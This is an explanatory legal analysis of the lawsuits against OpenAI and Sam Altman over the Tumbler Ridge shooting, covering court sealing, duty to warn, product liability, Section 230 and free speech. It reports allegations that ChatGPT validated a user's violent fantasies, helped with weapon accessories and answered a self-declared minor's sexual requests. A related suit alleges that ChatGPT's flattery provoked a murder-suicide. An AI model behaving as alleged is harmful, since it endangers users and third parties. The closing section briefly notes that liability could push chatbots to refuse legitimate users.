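### The dispute over secrecy

American court files are normally open to the public, and a party that wants to keep part of one secret, or "sealed", must justify it. Federal courts in California require compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, to seal documents closely connected to the substance of a case. These include the complaint, since it sets out what the case is about.

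The plaintiffs wanted the conversations published, but they first filed blacked-out complaints because of the court's local rules. Under those rules, a party that quotes material its opponent considers confidential must generally file it under seal at first. The opponent then has to persuade the judge to keep it secret.

OpenAI and Altman gave three reasons for sealing the conversations: the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act. Corley rejected all of them. She found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of showing specific, compelling reasons, The Canadian Press reported.

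The argument about the investigation failed partly because neither the RCMP nor any British Columbia government body had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. On privacy, Corley called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia law "vague". The requests had been before her for more than a month, and no person or public body from the province had claimed a privacy interest.

The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages but lets a message's recipient consent to it. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with services such as email in mind, where a company carries messages between people. ChatGPT users get replies from OpenAI's own product, which raised the harder question of whether OpenAI counts as a recipient. If it does, it may be able to consent to disclosing the conversations. The answer also has consequences for other chatbot users.

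Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied or that the company could not consent, so she did not need to decide what ChatGPT is under the Act. Another company, or OpenAI in another case, could still make a better argument. The conversations in this case became public because the plaintiffs had quoted them in a lawsuit and nobody proved a good enough reason to hide them. The order does not give the public a general right to read people's chatbot conversations.

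Corley called a blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the exchanges. Whoever gave the conversations to *Mother Jones* therefore made it harder for OpenAI to keep them sealed, whether or not that person had permission to share them. But prior publication was only one of her reasons, and the defendants would have had to justify secrecy even without the leak.

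### What stays secret

Corley granted two kinds of redaction, for weapons guidance and for references to living third parties, both of which the plaintiffs themselves had requested. According to Bot Mutiny, she identified only one living third party's name in the province's complaint.

She refused a third request from the plaintiffs, to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She considered ChatGPT's replies too important to the case to hide, because the plaintiffs allege that it responded to requests for violent sexual fantasies from a user who had said she was a minor.

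Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, had asked to join the case to argue for access. Corley denied the request as moot because her order had already settled the matter. The amended complaints came out on 8 December, Johnson reported. Corley also ordered the release of the plaintiffs' written arguments against moving the cases to Canada.

The complete conversation logs, a separate exhibit, were not part of that release.

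### The next dates

The parties have until 10 December 2026 to discuss how much of the full logs should remain secret, and until 17 December to file joint sealing requests. If they ask to seal only a small part, most of the logs could become public in early 2027, though the judge would first have to rule on the requests.

If Corley keeps the cases in California, she will have to rule on OpenAI's argument that the claims are invalid even if the alleged facts are true. The parties would then exchange documents and question witnesses on any claims that survive, unless they settle. Bot Mutiny found neither the plaintiffs' answer to OpenAI's argument nor a hearing date in the documents it reviewed on 7 December.

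Bryant's criminal trial in Seattle, due to start in December 2027, could slow that stage. She is an important witness to the shooter's plans, but she can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her while the charge is pending.

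## Whether OpenAI can be held liable

The victims' lawyers argue mainly that OpenAI should have told the police about Van Rootselaar and that ChatGPT was a dangerous product. The facts behind the first argument are better documented, since OpenAI admits that its staff reviewed her account and did not report it, but a court would have to extend existing law to accept this argument. The second fits existing law more easily, but it requires the plaintiffs to show that ChatGPT's replies helped cause the killings.

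If the cases stay in California, Judge Corley will have to decide whether either argument can go forward. EconoTimes reports that the hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027. At that stage, a judge normally assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are true and asks whether the plaintiffs would win anything by proving them. In its motion, OpenAI denies that Altman took part in the referral decision or that concern for its valuation, its image or a stock market listing influenced that decision, but these are disputes for a trial and carry little weight for now.

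The denial about Altman matters most for his own liability. A chief executive is not personally liable for everything the company does, so the plaintiffs have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing or directed it.

Corley may be able to consider the conversations themselves, because the plaintiffs quote them so heavily in their complaints. OpenAI says that more than 10,000 messages never mention the school or any plaintiff.

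### The duty to warn

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. The dispute over the referral is largely about whether OpenAI owed such a duty. In California, as in Canada, people generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else. For example, if a man hears his neighbour threaten to kill a relative and does nothing, the relative's family usually cannot sue him.

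Courts make an exception if the defendant has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or with the victim, such as a prison's relationship with its prisoners. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who relies on this exception must first establish the relationship, and that showing the defendant could have foreseen the harm is not enough. According to IT之家, OpenAI says it had no obligation to alert the police, and *Brown* supports that position.

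The plaintiffs' main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

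California's Supreme Court held that Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court did not extend this duty to the campus police, who also knew of the threat and had detained Poddar, because they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff.

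Maya Gebala's lawyers argue that the rule for therapists applies to OpenAI. They allege in their complaint, which Mother Jones quotes, that ChatGPT "engaged in the practice of psychology without licensure" and that this created a special relationship with users such as Van Rootselaar. They cite Altman's remark on a July 2025 podcast that young people especially use ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach".

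| | *Tarasoff* | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A psychologist and a patient | A company and a user who confided in its chatbot |
| Who knew | The psychologist heard the threat | ChatGPT answered the messages; staff read at least some of them |
| Victim | Unnamed but easy to identify | No known mention of the school or its students before the ban |
| Response | Called the campus police but did not warn the victim | Banned the account and told nobody outside the company |
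| Time until the killing | About two months | About eight months |

The comparison with therapy has some force, because Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT things that a patient might tell a psychologist. OpenAI also says the chatbot recommended professional help to her more than 500 times, so it was responding to signs of distress. But confiding in someone does not make that person a therapist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a doctor. OpenAI will argue that if pastors who met a suicidal man face to face had no such duty, a software company had none either.

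The theory also splits the therapist's role between ChatGPT, which conducted the supposed therapy, and OpenAI's reviewers, who judged the danger. The reviewers never spoke to Van Rootselaar, and ChatGPT could not call anyone. A court could treat both as parts of one company, since a hospital cannot avoid responsibility by dividing its work among departments, but that would be a new use of *Tarasoff*.

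OpenAI's monitoring may be a stronger basis for a claim than its chatbot's doctor-like manner. Under a separate rule, someone who takes on a task to protect other people must do it with reasonable care. OpenAI chose to scan for violence and to have staff decide on referrals. However, the rule usually also requires that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the defendant to do the task. The people of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was monitoring conversations, and a ban probably left them no worse off than no monitoring at all.

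### Victims nobody had named

In California, even a therapist's duty to warn depends on there being an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he got out. He killed a five-year-old boy within a day. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the neighbours or the offender's mother, because he had threatened no identifiable person. A later California statute likewise limits a psychotherapist's duty to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

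*Thompson* is probably the biggest obstacle to the claim about the police. The offender in that case had at least identified a neighbourhood. The real places in Van Rootselaar's published ChatGPT conversations are a mall and a high-rise in Alberta, and nobody could have worked out from them that students in a small British Columbia town were in danger.

The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have called the police, which does not require identifying potential victims. They can also argue that the court in *Thompson* was protecting public programmes that release offenders, a concern that does not apply to a private company. But that court rejected a duty to warn either the police or the neighbours, so Corley would need a convincing reason to treat OpenAI differently.

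Another Californian lawsuit against OpenAI fits *Tarasoff* more closely. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that the company's safety systems shut down the account of a man who was targeting her and that employees then restored it. She says she told OpenAI that she was his target and warned that ChatGPT was deepening his delusions. To recognise a duty to warn for chatbot companies, a court would have to extend the law less for a victim who had identified herself than for victims nobody could have named.

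### Negligence under Canadian law

A court in British Columbia would use a different test to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty, and Corley might have to use it too if she applied the province's law. Canadian judges ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough to justify a duty. They then consider whether wider policy reasons weigh against imposing one.

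The leading case on liability for failing to act is *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006). A guest drove home drunk from a private party and caused a crash that paralysed a teenager. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty of care. It described three situations in which courts had required people to act: when they invite others into a danger they have created or control, when they supervise someone vulnerable, and when they run a business or public service that carries responsibilities to the public. Bars, for example, can be liable when they let customers drive drunk. The plaintiffs could compare ChatGPT to a bar that keeps serving a drunk customer. But a bar employee can see that a customer is drunk and about to drive, while OpenAI's staff had to predict a crime from text.

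Canadian law is more flexible when the potential victims are unnamed. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of assaulting a sex worker told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in a Vancouver neighbourhood. The Supreme Court let the psychiatrist disclose this, accepting that a group of people could be identifiable enough to justify disclosure. The danger had to be "imminent", but the judges said this meant urgent, even if the attack was some time away. OpenAI's reviewers might have decided differently in June 2025 if they had read their own threshold that way.

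*Smith* permitted disclosure but did not require it, so it does not establish that OpenAI had to call the police. It does undermine any argument that a threat must stay confidential because it lacks a date or a named victim.

### Product liability

The plaintiffs avoid most of these problems if they can show that OpenAI helped create the danger. A company that sells a harmful product cannot defend itself by saying that the injured person was a stranger. California also applies strict liability, so plaintiffs need not prove carelessness if a defect in the product caused the injury, and bystanders can sue as well as customers. In British Columbia, the plaintiffs would have to prove negligence, which is another reason it matters which law applies.

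California courts use two tests for defective design. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would help the victims, because OpenAI knows far more than they do about what users would have lost if ChatGPT had been stricter.

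According to Mother Jones, Maya Gebala's lawyers say the defects are that ChatGPT will discuss anything, validate anyone and sustain a fixation over time. They compare OpenAI to Ford, which kept selling the Pinto in the 1970s after its engineers had warned that the car's fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash. In their view OpenAI's case is worse, because the dangerous features are what made ChatGPT popular. They also allege that OpenAI explained on a help page on its website how users with deactivated accounts could register again. If so, Van Rootselaar may have needed no special skill to return, and OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the ban was an effective safety measure.

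For product liability law to apply, ChatGPT has to count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply strict liability to the text because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. ChatGPT is software whose job is to produce text, so the decision supports arguments both ways.

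The most useful ruling for the victims is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. A California judge may adopt it but does not have to.

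In a later case, the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT provoked him by flattering and validating his beliefs. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the lawsuit. OpenAI had asked him to defer to a related case in state court. His ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether they are sound.

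The law professor Catherine Sharkey, in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), favours applying product liability to harm from AI, so that those best placed to prevent the harm pay for it. This reasoning fits Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI could change ChatGPT's replies for everyone, while the families had no say in how it worked. The usual objection is that a chatbot's alleged defect is often just something it wrote. A rule against validating violent fantasies is a rule about content, even though the complaint describes it as a matter of design.

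Some of the alleged failures look more like engineering problems than others. A system that recognises returning users, or ends a conversation after repeated danger signs, can work without anyone objecting to a particular idea. OpenAI announced a way to end such conversations in October 2026. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective. Plaintiffs may, however, use them to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. The restriction does not cover the changes OpenAI made with GPT-5 in August 2025, because they came six months before the attack.

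OpenAI can argue that its safeguards produced more than 1,800 refusals and that no design stops every determined user, but it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own mistakes.

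### Aiding and abetting

Accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting would be more serious than accusing it of carelessness, and harder to prove. Under California law, a person aids and abets a wrong if they know that someone else is going to commit it and give that person substantial help or encouragement. Knowing generally that some customers are dangerous is not enough.

The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule strictly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman from the Islamic State group had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and had done too little to remove it. All nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack,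 and that the companies had only provided the same services to the terrorists as to everyone else.

*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so it does not control a claim under California law, but judges are likely to follow its reasoning. Van Rootselaar used a service that, like Twitter, was open to nearly everyone. But Twitter's systems recommended posts written by other people, while ChatGPT wrote its replies for her. If ChatGPT helped her with weapon accessories, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI did more than let her use its service.

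Proving what OpenAI knew is the larger problem for the plaintiffs. Its staff knew about the shooter's first account in June 2025 and closed it. Most of the reported practical help came later, on a second account that OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack. Employees may therefore never have known what the shooter was planning while ChatGPT was still helping her. The plaintiffs could still establish knowledge by proving that someone had reviewed the second account, or by persuading a court that a company knows whatever its chatbot has processed. No established rule treats a program's processing of a message as a company's knowledge of a crime, and such a rule would treat OpenAI as knowing the secrets that hundreds of millions of people have told ChatGPT.

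### Causation

Each claim also requires proof that OpenAI's conduct made a difference. For the failure to call the police, the families must show that a call would probably have prevented the attack. If the jury thought that a report in June 2025 had a 40% chance of preventing it, the families would receive no damages, rather than 40% of them.

The guns that the RCMP returned are the plaintiffs' best evidence on this point. If Van Rootselaar used one of them at the school, a report might have led police to keep it. Otherwise, the plaintiffs must rely on a longer series of guesses about what officers and doctors would have done over the next eight months.

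Van Rootselaar's decision to kill does not automatically protect OpenAI from liability. A deliberate crime can relieve a defendant of liability for an earlier mistake, but not if the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. *Landeros v. Flood* (1976) resembles the allegations against OpenAI. A doctor treated a baby whose injuries showed that someone was beating her, did not report it and sent her home, where the abuse continued. California's Supreme Court held that the later beatings would not excuse the doctor if they had been foreseeable. However, state law required doctors to report such injuries, while no statute clearly required OpenAI to report a violent user.

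The product claim requires different proof. In California, the plaintiffs must show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, but not that it was the only cause. A weapon part made with ChatGPT's help would be stronger evidence than its encouragement, because the effect of that encouragement is hard to separate from the effect of Bryant's.

If a California jury found OpenAI partly responsible through carelessness, the company would pay only its own percentage of the damages for pain, grief and similar losses, though it could owe all of the financial losses. In British Columbia, each wrongdoer can owe a blameless victim the whole amount and must then try to recover the others' shares from them. OpenAI has asked for the case to be heard in Canada, where damages may be lower but it may lose some of the protection of California's limit.

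The province's lawsuit depends on the same proof. To recover what it spent on a victim's treatment, the province must generally show that OpenAI is legally responsible for that victim's injuries.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, has protected internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. Under Section 230, a court may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Facebook is therefore not usually liable for a user's defamatory post in the way a newspaper would be for an article.

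Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's content. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information loses the protection. Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT how people would see her after a mass shooting, and OpenAI's model wrote the answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-written text might fall outside Section 230, and the two legislators who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does.

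Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free-speech law, argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that companies should not expect Section 230 to cover false statements their models compose. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), on the grounds that the user's prompt and the training data supply the substance of an answer. Her argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a sentence from a website than when it composes a statement telling a user that she will have fans.

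Two decisions of the federal appeals court for California weaken the defence further. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the owner of a modelling website allegedly knew that rapists were using it to find victims. The court held that Section 230 did not block a claim for failing to warn, because the claim did not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast, because the claim concerned Snap's own design.

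The press has not reported that OpenAI relied on Section 230 in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Leaving out that defense would make sense, because to use it the company would have to argue that ChatGPT's words were someone else's.

### Free speech

OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in these cases. The First Amendment also applies to private lawsuits, because a court order to pay damages can suppress speech as effectively as a fine. American law protects even speech that promotes violence unless the speaker intends to produce immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. Courts have used similar reasoning to reject lawsuits over films and songs that allegedly inspired crimes or suicides.

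The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally deserves protection, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is speaking when a model produces words that its makers neither chose nor knew about. In *Garcia*, Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

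OpenAI could win the argument about output and still lose part of the case. Its defence is strongest for the violent stories, since novelists write them too, and for reassurance about violent thoughts. It is weaker for practical help. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has not conceded this.

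A California precedent does not require such an intention. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and held that the First Amendment did not excuse it from liability for a foreseeable danger merely because it had created that danger with words.

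Free speech is least relevant to the claim about the police, because the families' complaint is that OpenAI's staff said nothing to the RCMP. A company could object that a legal duty to report would force it to speak, but laws already require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse.

### Florida's lawsuits and criminal investigation

OpenAI is making some of the same arguments in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which a widow filed in federal court in Florida. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies it had a duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The widow argues that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

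Each set of plaintiffs has evidence that the other lacks. The widow can connect particular replies to the attack, while the Tumbler Ridge families are suing over a user whose messages OpenAI's staff had already read. If a Florida court ruled for OpenAI because the company could not have known of the danger, the ruling would therefore be of limited help in San Francisco. A ruling that chatbot companies have no duty to warn, whatever they know, would help OpenAI more, though it would rest on a different state's law.

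Florida's attorney general is also suing. The *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June, names Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants and begins by disputing a statement about ChatGPT's parental controls. An attorney general who sues over misleading claims to consumers can often win penalties or a court order without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

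On 14 October, attorneys general in eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled over its social media services.

The criminal investigation in Florida, which Mother Jones mentioned in April, faces a higher barrier than any of the lawsuits. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Florida law can punish people who help or advise a criminal as if they had committed the crime themselves, but prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the helper meant the crime to happen. ChatGPT cannot stand trial, and making a careless product decision is very different from intending to help a gunman. Prosecutors would need evidence about particular people at OpenAI, or a theory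 of corporate crime based on recklessness.

### What a ruling would mean for other companies

Corley's decision would not bind other judges, and on most of these questions she has to predict how California's Supreme Court would rule. An appeal could lead that court to answer them directly. Other chatbot companies and their insurers would still read her ruling closely, because few courts have considered what a company owes to people its users attack.

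If she finds no duty to warn, companies could go on setting their own referral thresholds, and pressure for change would fall on legislators. If she lets the claim proceed because OpenAI's staff had read the messages, companies would have a reason to report more users but also to read fewer messages. The court could reduce that second incentive by asking what a careful company would have noticed, but that would come close to requiring companies to monitor private conversations.

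Product liability creates a different incentive. If OpenAI can be liable for how ChatGPT responds, not knowing about a particular user is no defence, so the company has a reason to monitor conversations and find dangerous replies before someone acts on them. This liability could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse more crime writers, historians and frightened people who need to talk. It might also extend to developers who release models for people to run on their own computers. These developers never see the conversations and so cannot report anyone, but a victim could still argue that they had released a defective product.
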